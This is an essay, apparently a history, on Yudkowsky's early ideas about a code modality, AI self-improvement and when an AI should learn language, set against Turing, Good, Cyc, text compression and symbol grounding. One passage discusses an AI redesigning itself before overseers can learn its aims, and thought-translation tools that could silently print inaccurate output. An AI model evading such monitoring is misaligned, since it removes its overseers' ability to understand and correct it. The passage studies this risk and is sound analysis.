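A code modality would perceive programs the way vision perceives objects. Yudkowsky (2000), in *What is a codic cortex?*, insisted that the comparison was exact and that the modality would not turn goals into designs. When someone looks at a knife, the visual system finds the edge before the person thinks about what a sharp edge is useful for. An AI would likewise perceive a program's features before thinking about their purpose.

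In 2002 Yudkowsky proposed testing whether an AI could see two different programs for finding Fibonacci numbers as the same piece of code, just as a person who tilts a chess pawn still sees the same pawn. The Fibonacci sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program, which calls itself, finds the thirtieth number by finding the twenty-ninth and twenty-eighth in the same way and adding them. An iterative program starts with 1 and 1 and repeatedly adds the latest two numbers. Both arrive at 832,040, although their instructions look quite different.

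The example is harder than the pawn comparison suggests. In its simplest form, the recursive program makes about 1.7 million calls to compute the thirtieth Fibonacci number, because it keeps recalculating earlier ones. The iterative program needs only 28 additions. Most programmers would call these different algorithms for the same task, and an AI trying to make itself faster would need to notice the difference. The comparison allows for this, since someone looking at a tilted pawn sees both the pawn and the tilt, but the modality would have to register how a program works as well as what it computes.

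It also could not recognize every such pair, because Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always produce the same results. Yudkowsky was not asking for this. He thought a modality that worked equally well on all possible programs would probably be badly designed, because perception depends on the world being fairly orderly. In the human eye, only the light receptors would work on any pattern of dots. The next layer compresses the image in a way that is useful only for the kinds of scenes people normally see.

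In *Sensory modality for code*, a later reader of the 2002 paper tried to work out how to build such a modality. The post begins with robot soccer, in which a program can turn a camera image into the positions of the robots and the ball and discard details such as the robots' texture. For code, the reader suggested replacing groups of instructions with "black boxes", labeled with what they do and what they connect to, and then grouping the boxes in the same way. The labels were the difficult part. It is fairly easy to write a shorter description of a piece of code, but a label has to capture what the code does and leave out how it was written. The Fibonacci test poses the same problem, since the two programs would need matching labels.

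### Improving code without conversation

Yudkowsky thought that even a "relatively primitive general intelligence" might program better than people do if it had a code modality. This follows from his comparison of human programmers to blind painters. A toddler can recognize a cat in a photograph, while a brilliant mathematician with only a printed list of the pixel values would struggle. If human programmers are in the mathematician's position, their difficulty is a poor guide to how much intelligence programming requires.

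Speed and patience would also help. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer in 2002 could carry out billions of steps. A skilled person may still beat an optimizing compiler on a short, critical stretch of code, but the compiler can work on every line of a long program, where a person would get bored. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently advanced AI could apply the same kind of effort to a program's design. At first it would work on small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that its programmers supplied.

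The strongest argument for leaving language until later is that a more intelligent AI would learn it more easily. If an AI can make itself more intelligent by working on its code, it makes sense to give it that ability first and teach English to a later version.

But the programmers would have to build the modality without having one themselves, and code is hard to perceive because small changes to it can have large effects. The AI also cannot judge an improvement unless it knows what the code is for, and Yudkowsky expected that the programmers would probably have to explain this to a young AI. If the goal was speed, they could do so without words, since the AI would only need to measure the running time. But many programs have purposes that are much easier to describe than to measure.

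He tracked an AI's progress with code on three scales, each divided into four epochs:

| Epoch | Understanding of code | Self-improvement | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes code but not its method, like an optimizing compiler | Applies fixed routines until they find nothing more | The AI helps no more than an ordinary compiler |
| 2 | Grasps simple purposes of code | Finds more improvements with more computing, at a steeply rising cost | The AI improves a few components, too little to speed up the project |
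| 3 | Can invent and test algorithms, using simple measures of usefulness | Usually has more improvements in view, but needs programmers to open up new kinds | The AI does a significant share, but programmers supply nearly all the creativity |
| 4 | Connects its idea of intelligence to its own code and can add new mental processes | Sometimes becomes smart enough to see new kinds of improvement | Both make similar improvements, but programmers do it better or have more time |

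An AI could be in different epochs on the three scales at the same time. On the self-improvement scale, the biggest change is leaving the second epoch, where each gain takes far more computing than the last. If the computing required doubled each time, the tenth improvement would take 512 times as much as the first. By the fourth epoch, an improvement can make the AI better at finding others.

Yudkowsky ended the table's scales there, but acknowledged the obvious further steps of the AI catching up with its programmers and then overtaking them. He said that AI researchers generally considered the subject taboo. He compared the process to a row of dominoes, where the effect of tipping one depends on the arrangement of the rest. Nobody knew how much intelligence an AI would need before each improvement reliably led to the next.

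### How firmly he held to the order

In 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that language "need not be implemented immediately" and that an AI could deliberate without it. He also called human conversation an "extremely attractive goal" and had no doubt that developers would attempt it as early as possible. He wrote that real communication might come much later, but he did not commit to having an AI rewrite its own code before it learned to talk.

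He expected some of the important work on code to come late as well. He thought a code modality was unlikely to be attainable in the early stages, though he also included one among three modalities reasonable for a very primitive AI. He may have had different versions in mind, since the modality could interpret anything from a simplified teaching language to the machine code of the AI's own hardware, and a version for the teaching language would be much easier to build. He thought recursive self-improvement would also have to wait until the AI had considerable general intelligence.

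The definition of "infrahuman" excludes an AI that can neither communicate nor learn to. If recursive self-improvement requires roughly infrahuman intelligence, the AI would be able to learn language by then and might already have done so. If it requires less, code could come before language. Yudkowsky did not say which he expected, though he thought an AI could start to improve on its programmers' work before it matched human intelligence overall. The idea that language comes after recursive self-improvement is therefore an inference from the paper, and an AI that learned to talk first would also fit what he wrote.

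Yudkowsky's earlier writings put more emphasis on code but mostly leave the order of development open. When he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* in 1998, he also called it "Notes on the Design of Self-Enhancing Intelligences", which shows his priorities but not a sequence. *The Plan to Singularity* does give a sequence, but a commercial one. He wanted companies to use AI first as an intelligent debugger and later as part of programming languages, to give the languages some common sense. The plan's timeline included a self-optimizing compiler on the way to "Transcendence".

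A debugger can work without using natural language, but Yudkowsky chose this approach largely because it could reduce the cost of software. By his figure, information technology then made up half of US capital spending. He also wanted to avoid promising to replace human experts, which he regarded as the great failed promise of AI. After founding the Singularity Institute, he marked much of the plan as obsolete.

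In April 2001, a reader named Jim Fehlinger complained that he could not tell whether *Coding a Transhuman AI* treated language as what intelligence is made of or as a side effect of it, since he had found vague hints of both. Yudkowsky replied that he was glad to be out of that debate and restated how the layers of the design depend on one another. Concepts are more basic than words in that ordering, but it does not determine when an AI should learn to speak.

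Yudkowsky came closest to a definite order in his milestones of August 2001, which divided the work into three stages. In the first, the AI develops general intelligence, while simple heuristics modify one another without any understanding. In the second, it uses its intelligence to understand and redesign itself, and eventually rewrites itself in machine code. In the third, teachers help bring its skills, especially in design, up to the human level. Its thoughts would start out about as complex as "See Spot run" and later gain the freedom of grammatical sentences, but he did not require the AI to put any of them into words.

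Fluent conversation plausibly belongs in the third stage, since human-level skills come last. But the lack of a language milestone is not strong evidence, because the first two stages overlap a good deal and Yudkowsky admitted leaving out many things, including memory and the senses. He also expected the third-stage teachers to teach the AI whatever it asked about, so it would need some way of asking by then, which it could have acquired at any earlier point.

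The order matters for safety. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have the complete structure for what he called Friendliness, meaning that it would benefit people and not harm them, before it moved to machine code. He thought programmers could build this structure during the first stage, but that it would have little real content yet. He also advised them to allow for a rapid rise in intelligence that began in the first or second stage. In that case, an AI might be redesigning itself before anyone could ask it what it was trying to do, and its programmers would need another way to find out.

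### Reading the thoughts of an AI that cannot talk

Yudkowsky proposed recording the AI's thoughts and translating them into a form people could understand. The programmers might also need to pass structures of concepts to the AI, but neither task would require the AI to understand or produce human language. A computer can save a program's exact state, so the AI would be much easier to observe than a person.

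In the key game, for example, the record might show that the AI had formed a new concept, number 212, from the colors of five keys, then applied it to object 9 and predicted that the object would open the lock. After testing concept 212 on a few hundred objects, the programmers could label it "red". Their translation program would then print "Object 9 is red, so it should open the lock", a sentence the AI itself would not need.

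The translation would be accurate only if the programmers had labeled the AI's concepts correctly. For example, the AI might have learned "takes about 20 milliseconds to process" instead of "five". On ordinary groups of billiard balls, its concept would match the groups of five, so the programmers would wrongly label it "five". The printed thoughts would look correct until the AI met five objects that took longer to process. Other concepts might have no English equivalent. People would also have trouble keeping up with a fast AI, particularly if it followed several lines of thought at once, which Yudkowsky considered possible for an advanced AI.

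Self-improvement would make this harder. If the AI changed how it stored its concepts, the translation program could stop working or, worse, keep printing plausible sentences that were no longer accurate. The programmers could let the AI update the program, but they would then be relying on the AI's own account of its thoughts. Yudkowsky described the entire proposal in one sentence and did not address this problem.

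## Rival plans that put language earlier

The people who wanted an AI to have language sooner mostly wanted this because talking and reading are much faster ways to learn than trial and error. Language also lets programmers ask an AI what it is doing, though they may not be able to trust the answer. The plans differ in how much an AI would need to know before it could use language at all.

### Turing's child machine

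In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He estimated that sixty programmers working at his pace might write the machine's program in fifty years if they never threw anything away, so he looked for a quicker method. He suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind, which he hoped would be fairly simple, and then educating it.

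Turing thought that teaching by rewards and punishments alone would be far too slow, because the number of them limits how much a pupil can learn. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" was a blow. The poem has over a thousand characters, and identifying each one from 27 possibilities (the letters and the space) takes nearly five yes-or-no answers, so the child would need roughly five thousand answers. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels through which a teacher could give the machine orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one.

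This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's microtasks, in which the AI is told at each gate only whether its choice was correct, which is at most one bit of information. But Turing was counting only what comes from the teacher. An AI in the billiard-ball world also perceives the balls and can notice a good deal about them without feedback.

Turing ended "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" with two suggestions for where to start. Researchers could begin with an abstract activity such as chess, or they could give the machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought they should try both. The second proposal is closer to Yudkowsky's than it first appears, because the machine would see things as it heard their names. The main difference is that Turing's teacher would name things from the start.

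Turing doubted that eyes were essential for learning. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Yudkowsky's imaginary learner, blind and deaf and facing a pile of Chinese web pages, is worse off than Keller, who could touch things and had a teacher who spelled their names into her hand.

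### Good on the economy of meaning

Long before Yudkowsky, the statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He expected the first such machine to need a strong command of ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends on natural language, or on something closer to it than to formal logic.

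Much of the paper is about meaning, which Good regarded as a way to save space. If each fact can be worded in a hundred ways, a machine that stored wordings would need a hundred entries per fact and 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to connect two facts. A machine that stored meanings would need one entry per fact and one link. So Good too wanted a layer of meaning beneath language, even though he wanted language early.

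One way to get this would be to invent a language with a single standard form for every statement, but he suspected this might be logically impossible. He preferred an artificial neural network that would learn meanings through reward and punishment, much as a child does. In his account, a child first treats a word as one more property of an object, like its look or smell. The child gradually learns how likely people are to use a particular word for an object, and how likely they are to mean a particular object by a word. For example, people often call a spaniel a "dog", but someone who hears "spaniel" can be much surer what kind of animal to expect. Associations between words come later.

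In Good's account, the word is part of what the child learns about the object, whereas Yudkowsky treats it as a tag added to a concept that already works without it. The two agreed about where most of the difficulty lies. Good was more impressed by a baby's ability to become familiar with the world than by anything that comes later, and he concluded that building a machine as intelligent as an ape would be most of the struggle.

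### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, who wrote EURISKO, drew a different lesson from it than Yudkowsky did. EURISKO ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields, and Lenat had expected a shortage of computing time to be what finally stopped it. Instead, he decided, it had started out knowing too little. In their account of the plan for Cyc, the common-sense knowledge base he began in 1984, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, compared such programs to a campfire that is too small and too far from the trees to start a major blaze. (Edward Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules.)

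One rival plan called for three stages over three decades. People would first enter a broad base of knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. When it reached the limits of what people knew, it would have to make discoveries through its own research. The estimate for the first stage was under a million entries, about two hundred person-years of work, $50 million and a decade.

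They thought reading could not come first because understanding ordinary sentences takes so much knowledge. In "The ink is in the pen", the pen is something to write with, but in "The box is in the pen", it is an enclosure. Nothing in the grammar shows this, so a reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens.

Two decades later, Panton, Matuszek and colleagues (2006), in *Common Sense Reasoning*, described the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem, since a program needs common sense to understand the texts from which it might learn common sense. They added that the texts were unlikely to contain the most basic knowledge. A history book will report that someone assassinated President Lincoln, but not that he was no longer president two months later, or that dead people stay dead.

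This is a good argument against expecting to find such facts written down. It is a weaker argument against learning them from text indirectly, because writers who never state that the dead stay dead still write as if it were true. Biographers, for example, do not describe their subjects doing things after they die, and a program that looked for patterns across enough biographies might pick this up.

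Cyc's first stage, in which people entered knowledge by hand, never really ended. Around 1989, the team had about half a million entries and expected to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when learning by reading would become the more efficient method. Lenat (1995) wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point". But Cyc had only about a million rules and assertions in 1994, and Panton and colleagues still wrote in 2006 that knowledge "must be hand-crafted and entered into Cyc". By 2017 it had about 24.5 million, after well over a thousand person-years of work.

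Yudkowsky would have expected this, since Cyc's entries are symbols defined by other symbols. Lenat and Feigenbaum recognized the problem, noting that everyday language is full of metaphors that eventually rest on physical experiences such as up, down, cold and pain. They planned to describe these experiences to Cyc in enough detail for it to reason about people who had them, but in Yudkowsky's view this would only have added more symbols.

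### Text compression as a test of intelligence

The most direct rival to Yudkowsky's order came from data compression. A lossless compression program shrinks a file so that a matching program can restore it exactly. In *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Matt Mahoney (1999) argued that compressing English as well as possible is harder than passing Turing's imitation game. If so, researchers could test an AI by the size of its compressed file instead of by a judge's verdict. This approach does not require an AI to perceive things before it reads about them.

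A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely text and longer codes to unlikely text. If a piece of text *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the ideal length for its code is

−log₂ *p*(*x*) bits.

Each halving of the probability therefore adds one bit. (Good had used the same expression in 1965 for the amount of information in a statement.) Mahoney's example was the unfinished sentence "Roses are ___". Suppose that the next word is "red". The cost of storing it depends on what the program knows, as these invented probabilities show:

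| What the program knows | Probability it gives "red" | Cost of "red" |
|---|---|---|
| A list of 32,768 words, all equally likely | 1/32,768 | 15 bits |
| That an adjective is likely here | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| What roses usually look like | 1/4 | 2 bits |

Some knowledge of grammar saves five bits, and some knowledge of roses saves another eight.

A method called arithmetic coding turns such probabilities into codes. The program starts with the range of numbers from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next word a stretch whose length equals the word's probability. "Red" might get the stretch from 0.5 to 0.75. In binary, every number in that stretch begins 0.10, so two digits are enough to identify it. The program then divides this stretch among the words that could follow "red", and so on to the end of the text. The length of the final stretch equals the probability of the whole text, and the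 program stores a short binary number that falls inside it. To restore the text, a program makes the same predictions, divides the range in the same way and, at each step, picks the word whose stretch contains the number.

Arithmetic coding comes so close to the ideal length that performance "depends entirely on how well the predictor does", according to Mahoney's *Neural Network Compression FAQ*. A compressor also implies predictions. One that uses 2 bits for "red" and 12 for "expensive" has in effect given them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/4,096.

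Overconfidence is costly. Suppose that in some text roses are red half the time and white the other half. A program that gives each color a probability of 1/2 spends one bit every time. A program that gives red 90 percent and white 10 percent spends 0.15 bits on "red" but 3.32 on "white", an average of 1.74. In general, the average length is

−Σ *L*(*x*) log₂ *M*(*x*),

where *L*(*x*) is how often *x* really occurs and *M*(*x*) is the program's estimate. This is smallest when the two are equal.

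Mahoney thought compression was a harder test than the imitation game. In that game, a machine that always said roses were red might seem more human than the person, because it would always give the answer the judge most expected. But a compressor that assigned all the probability to "red" would be unable to encode a sentence about a white rose.

A program with accurate probabilities could also hold a conversation. According to Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, it could answer a question *q* by working out the probability of each possible answer *a*:

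*p*(*a* | *q*) = *p*(*qa*) / *p*(*q*),

where *qa* is the question followed by the answer. If the program's probabilities matched a person's, so would its answers.

Human performance is the standard for the test. Around 1950, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character in English text and used the results to estimate that each character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits. If all 27 characters were equally likely, each would take 4.75 bits to store. In 1999 Mahoney tried seven compression programs on two novels, and the best achieved 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 on *Far from the Madding Crowd*. He then scrambled the text by swapping letters within words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. This worsened the better compressors' results more, which suggests that they had been making more use of grammar and meaning.

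In 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter funded a prize for compressing the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. The total size includes the program that restores the file, since otherwise a contestant could hide the whole text inside it. Bowery (2006), in *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, posted Mahoney's case for the 50,000-euro prize to an online newsgroup. Mahoney relied on Hutter's proof about an agent seeking rewards in an unknown environment that a computer could simulate. The agent does best if it assumes that the shortest program consistent with all its observations controls the environment. Finding that program amounts to compressing the observations perfectly. However, the theorem gives the contest only loose support, because no method can always find the shortest program and Wikipedia is not an environment in which an agent acts.

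Some supporters were too optimistic about what the scores meant. In May 2007, the programmer Alexander Ratushnyak reduced the file to 16,481,655 bytes, or 1.319 bits per character. Baldrson's *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* took Shannon's upper estimate of 1.3 as the level of human performance. Ratushnyak got below 1.3 in 2009, but his program could not hold a conversation. Shannon's figures were for plain letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file also has capitals, punctuation, links and formatting codes, and Mahoney had already pointed out that nobody had measured how well people could predict it.

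Newsgroup readers also disagreed about whether exact compression rewards intelligence at all. Ben Rudiak-Gould argued that a complete record of physics experiments might compress to a few kilobytes of physical theory and terabytes of random noise, so understanding the theory would barely reduce the file's size (Rudiak-Gould and Bowery, 2006).

Text has much less noise than this. Mahoney calculated that if there are a thousand ways to word a sentence, the choice of wording takes only about ten bits (log₂ 1,000), while a sentence of a hundred characters takes roughly a hundred bits in all. But the objection applies to some kinds of understanding. Suppose a text contains another of the Cyc team's examples, "The police arrested the protestors because they feared violence", and later mentions who was afraid. A program that couldn't tell would give the police and the protestors a probability of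 1/2 each and use one bit. A program that understood the sentence might give the police 15/16 and use 0.09 bits. It would save less than one bit by solving a problem that AI researchers had failed to solve for decades. A compressor can therefore improve its score a great deal by learning spelling and common phrases before this kind of understanding makes much difference.

Mahoney called it "an open question" whether a program could learn to model language from unlabeled text alone, and he did not know whether the benchmark would lead to AI. But he thought people could acquire from words any knowledge that a test in words could detect. A blind person who has been told that the sky is blue can correctly say so. People can't learn to swim from words alone, but a written test can't show whether someone can swim.

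The example does not quite answer Yudkowsky, because the blind person already understands most of the words from other experience. Someone who had only text would have to learn "sky", "is" and "blue" together. Yudkowsky doubted that any series of small steps could lead a learner from easy patterns in text to its meaning. The compression approach at least offers a possible series, since a program can start with common letters and go on to words and grammar, and each thing it learns makes the compressed file slightly shorter.

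Mahoney's predictions about method have held up better than his predictions about how much text would be needed. He expected programs that learned from text to beat hand-coded knowledge, and cited Cyc's 22 years of effort as a warning. Language models do learn from text, and training them to predict the next token in effect trains them to compress. But in *Ph.D. Dissertation Status*, he estimated that a solution would need only about 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters. He later noted that a person reads and hears about a gigabyte of language in a lifetime, and he worried that a much larger collection would lead programs to count phrases rather than learn rules. A trillion tokens of English is about four trillion characters, hundreds of times his upper figure. Language models are trained on far more text than any person encounters, which may mean that people get something important from elsewhere, as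 Yudkowsky believed.

The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* had winners in 2021 and 2023, but its rules in practice exclude large language models because of their size. A model with a billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, twenty times the size of the original 100-million-byte file.

### The 2008 debate over Cyc

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a shared blog whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early versions of the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s to become better at building tools. The team did not race ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights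 as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of the competitor, which is slow for a team of people with tools and could be fast for an AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky turned to Cyc on 1 December, after Yudkowsky had praised EURISKO and dismissed Lenat's later work as a waste. Hanson replied that anyone who admired EURISKO so much should take seriously the lesson that Lenat, its creator, drew from it. Lenat had concluded that AI researchers overrate architecture, the basic design of a system, and that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson found this plausible. He granted that people could criticize many of Cyc's particular choices, but he expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge if knowledge mattered nearly as much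 as Lenat thought.

Yudkowsky answered with the renaming test. He argued that if someone replaced all of Cyc's English names with random symbols, it would be left with some simple mathematics and logic and no knowledge of the real world. He also objected that Cyc lacked many other parts of a mind, including senses and a way to act. Hanson replied that conversation is a kind of action. He added that if someone replaced every word a person heard or spoke with a random symbol, the person could no longer converse either, so the test would miss the knowledge that makes conversation possible.

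Hanson had a point about conversation, but the person in his example, unlike Cyc, would still recognize a hamburger. The test is better for finding out what a system can do besides exchange words than for proving that it knows nothing.

Hanson also expected that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. One commenter questioned this assumption and was later proved right, when developers trained language models on ordinary writing without needing Cyc. Hanson and Lenat were right that an AI would need an enormous amount of content, but nobody had to put it into a special form by hand. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc was a dead end, though he had also told Goertzel in 2002 that a young AI could not learn from the web.

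### Words as levers

Yudkowsky's essays from these years give the same account of words as his early designs. *Artificial Addition* (2007) expands his story about storing sums one at a time into a parable about a field of experts. One expert wants a machine that learns how numbers are related as children do, by watching groups of apples. Another wants a machine that understands natural language, so it can find sums on the web. Yudkowsky objects that neither expert knows what addition is, so both are only proposing new ways to collect answers.

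The expert with the apples is rather like Yudkowsky in 2001, who planned to teach an AI about "three" with billiard balls. Yudkowsky could reply that his design specified a procedure, pairing things off, and did not leave everything to experience. But the parable leaves out the possibility that a machine might work out the rule for itself by reading enough sums, even if its designers could not have written the rule down.

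In March 2008, *Words as Mental Paintbrush Handles* compared a word to a pointer. That July, *Detached Lever Fallacy* made the same point with a story from an old science fiction show. A captain boards an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pries off the lever that controls this ability and installs it on his own ship. Yudkowsky thought programmers did the same when they typed "apple" into a semantic net. The word works on another person because that person has similar machinery for seeing, handling and tasting apples, and without that machinery it is as useless as the detached lever. He thought a computer might have such machinery, but that programmers could not get it by copying the word.

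In the same essay, Yudkowsky rejects the popular idea that an AI would grow up kind if it had kind parents. He argues that a good upbringing works on a child because the child's brain already has complicated machinery for responding to it. The objection would also apply to Turing's child machine, since Turing hoped that a child's mind would contain little mechanism and be easy to program.

### Yudkowsky's later verdicts

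By his own account, Yudkowsky had given up the 2002 theory as a way to build an AI, but he kept its view that a word is useful only to a mind with something for it to call up. He also remained interested in self-improvement. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he named only one technological threshold he cared about, the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He added that nobody had a graph of progress toward it. He did not expect the first strong AIs to use algorithms discovered through neuroscience. The 2002 paper drew heavily on neuroscience, but even then he had advised against copying human vision.

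Yudkowsky discussed language models at length with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in late 2021 (Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021). The year before, OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the view he associated with Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic and had made something like an advance prediction of the model. But he was not persuaded that making the same kind of model much larger would produce human-level performance. When Ngo asked what he had predicted between 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before it reached general intelligence, Yudkowsky could not think of anything in particular.

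Yudkowsky described what GPT-3 did as a broad but "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking". When Ngo asked about a future model that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor, Yudkowsky asked whether its arguments would be new or ones it had read. If it had read them, he thought, it could win the debate and still be unable to do science. His verdict on GPT-3 was reasonable at the time, but it is a poor guide to later models, which go far beyond rearranging what they have read.

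In 2023 Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was in some ways a bit beyond where he had expected this approach to lead. He also argued that a program would need to be at least as smart as a person to predict that person's words very accurately, because it would have to work out what the person would think of next. Mahoney had made much the same connection between prediction and intelligence in 1999, but he expected a perfect predictor to give the answers a human would give. Yudkowsky thought that a program able to predict everyone on the internet would be quite alien, playing whichever person the text called for.

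## Whether concepts can be learned from text

Yudkowsky's case against learning from text contains two independent claims. According to the renaming argument, even a reader who has eaten hamburgers and sat on chairs could not tell from the links between symbols whether G0025 meant "hamburger" or "chair". Harnad's dictionary example concerns a learner that has never encountered either object and so has nothing to attach the symbols to. Experiments since 2017 are strong evidence against the renaming argument. They bear less directly on the dictionary example, whose best-known modern version is a story about an octopus.

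### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses it to communicate. Understanding an expression means getting from *e* to *i*, but a language model's training data contain an enormous number of *e*'s and no *i*'s.

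In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that is good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear later attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and needs a weapon, the octopus cannot help.

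Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models handle such requests easily. They were trained on far more text than two people's chat, but Bender and Koller had said that the amount of text was irrelevant. Their argument poorly predicted what text prediction could achieve, but its claim about meaning is harder to refute. They defined meaning as a link to something outside language, and good advice about bears does not prove that the link exists.

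They also pointed out that Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and that toddlers learn a new word much better from someone who is paying attention to the same object. This is good evidence about toddlers, but a learner with thousands of times as much language may not need the same help.

Later versions of the argument are more careful. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) applies Harnad's question to neural networks, which compute with lists of numbers instead of symbols, and finds that they face a similar problem. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models exploit grounding they do not possess, since people with bodies wrote the text. In *Language writ large*, Harnad still holds that ChatGPT lacks grounding, but suggests that some of its coherence comes from constraints that human language has at large scale.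 *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves a narrower claim, that systems learning from sentences without their context end up with an impoverished representation of what speakers intended. Such a system could fail to recognize "It's cold in here" as a request to close the window, for example, and still know what cold is.

Benjamin Spiegel argues for embodiment in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He says that untying a knot or repairing a car is not a problem about symbols, and that fluent text can hide the difference. Someone who has seen fridges and apples knows that "The fridge is in the apple" is wrong. Given enough text, a program could instead learn a grammatical rule that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With a great many such rules, it would write like someone who understood the sizes of things. This is a fair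 warning against judging understanding by fluency, but it does not explain how a learner could store so many separate rules in less space than a few facts about size.

Bender and Koller also proposed a test that researchers have since come close to running. They imagined training a system on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, then showing it a picture and asking how many of the dogs were jumping. They called this test ridiculous because they thought the form of English sentences holds no information about which things in the world the words refer to.

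### Four words and 24 pairings

Suppose that someone replaces "hamburger", "sandwich", "plate" and "chair" with random tokens throughout a library. A program can still measure how similarly the library uses any two tokens, for instance by checking how often they have the same neighbors. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, it might find:

| Similarity in text | G0025 | G0108 | G0311 | G0742 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
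| G0025 | – | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| G0108 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| G0311 | 8 | 2 | – | 4 |
| G0742 | 6 | 3 | 4 | – |

Someone who has never opened the library, but has seen the four things, scores how much they look alike and how often they turn up together:

| Perceived similarity | Hamburger | Sandwich | Plate | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburger | – | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Sandwich | 9 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Plate | 5 | 4 | – | 3 |
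| Chair | 1 | 2 | 3 | – |

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair the tokens with the things. To score a pairing, take each of the six pairs of tokens, find the difference between its similarity in the text and the similarity of the corresponding things, and add up the differences:

mismatch = Σ |*T*(*a*, *b*) − *P*(*a*′, *b*′)|.

Here *T* is the similarity of tokens *a* and *b* in the text, and *P* is the perceived similarity of *a*′ and *b*′, the things paired with those tokens.

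The best pairing makes G0025 the hamburger, G0311 the sandwich, G0742 the plate and G0108 the chair. Its mismatch is 2, because the tables differ by one point each on hamburgers and sandwiches and on hamburgers and plates. Swapping the hamburger and the sandwich raises the mismatch to 6, and swapping the sandwich and the plate raises it to 8. The other 21 pairings range from 12 to 22. All six pairings that make G0025 the chair score at least 18, so in this example the question that Yudkowsky thought unanswerable has a clear answer.

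The match would not be unique if the similarities were more symmetrical. If a stool replaced the plate, and both tables listed a similarity of 9 between the two foods, 9 between the two seats and 1 for every mixed pair, eight pairings would fit perfectly. G0025 would be a hamburger in two of them and a chair in two others. Adding the plate back as a fifth item, with a similarity of 5 to each food and 2 to each seat, would reduce the eight pairings to four. G0025 would then certainly be a food, but it could be either one. Every extra word with its own pattern of similarities makes such ties less likely, so a large vocabulary is easier to decipher in principle than a small one.

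However, the method needs the second table. Contrary to the renaming argument, a reader with experience of the world can use the method to work out what the tokens mean, but the octopus cannot, because it has only the table from the text.

### Matching without a dictionary

Ten words can be paired in 3,628,800 ways and twenty in more than two billion billion, so larger problems need a better method than trying every pairing. In 2017 Alexis Conneau, Guillaume Lample and colleagues at Facebook found one for translation. They started with word embeddings that other researchers had made from Wikipedia, separately for each language, with 300 numbers per word. A rotation changes these numbers but keeps the distances between words, so the team looked for a rotation *W* that would lay the English words *X* over the Spanish words *Y*.

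They trained *W* against a second network until that network could no longer reliably distinguish rotated English embeddings from real Spanish ones. They then used the pairs of words that were each other's closest neighbors as a provisional dictionary, and adjusted the rotation to minimize ‖*WX* − *Y*‖², the total squared distance between the words in each pair. Without being given any translations, the program ranked a correct Spanish word first for 81.7 percent of the English test words. A comparable method that started from a dictionary scored 81.4 percent.

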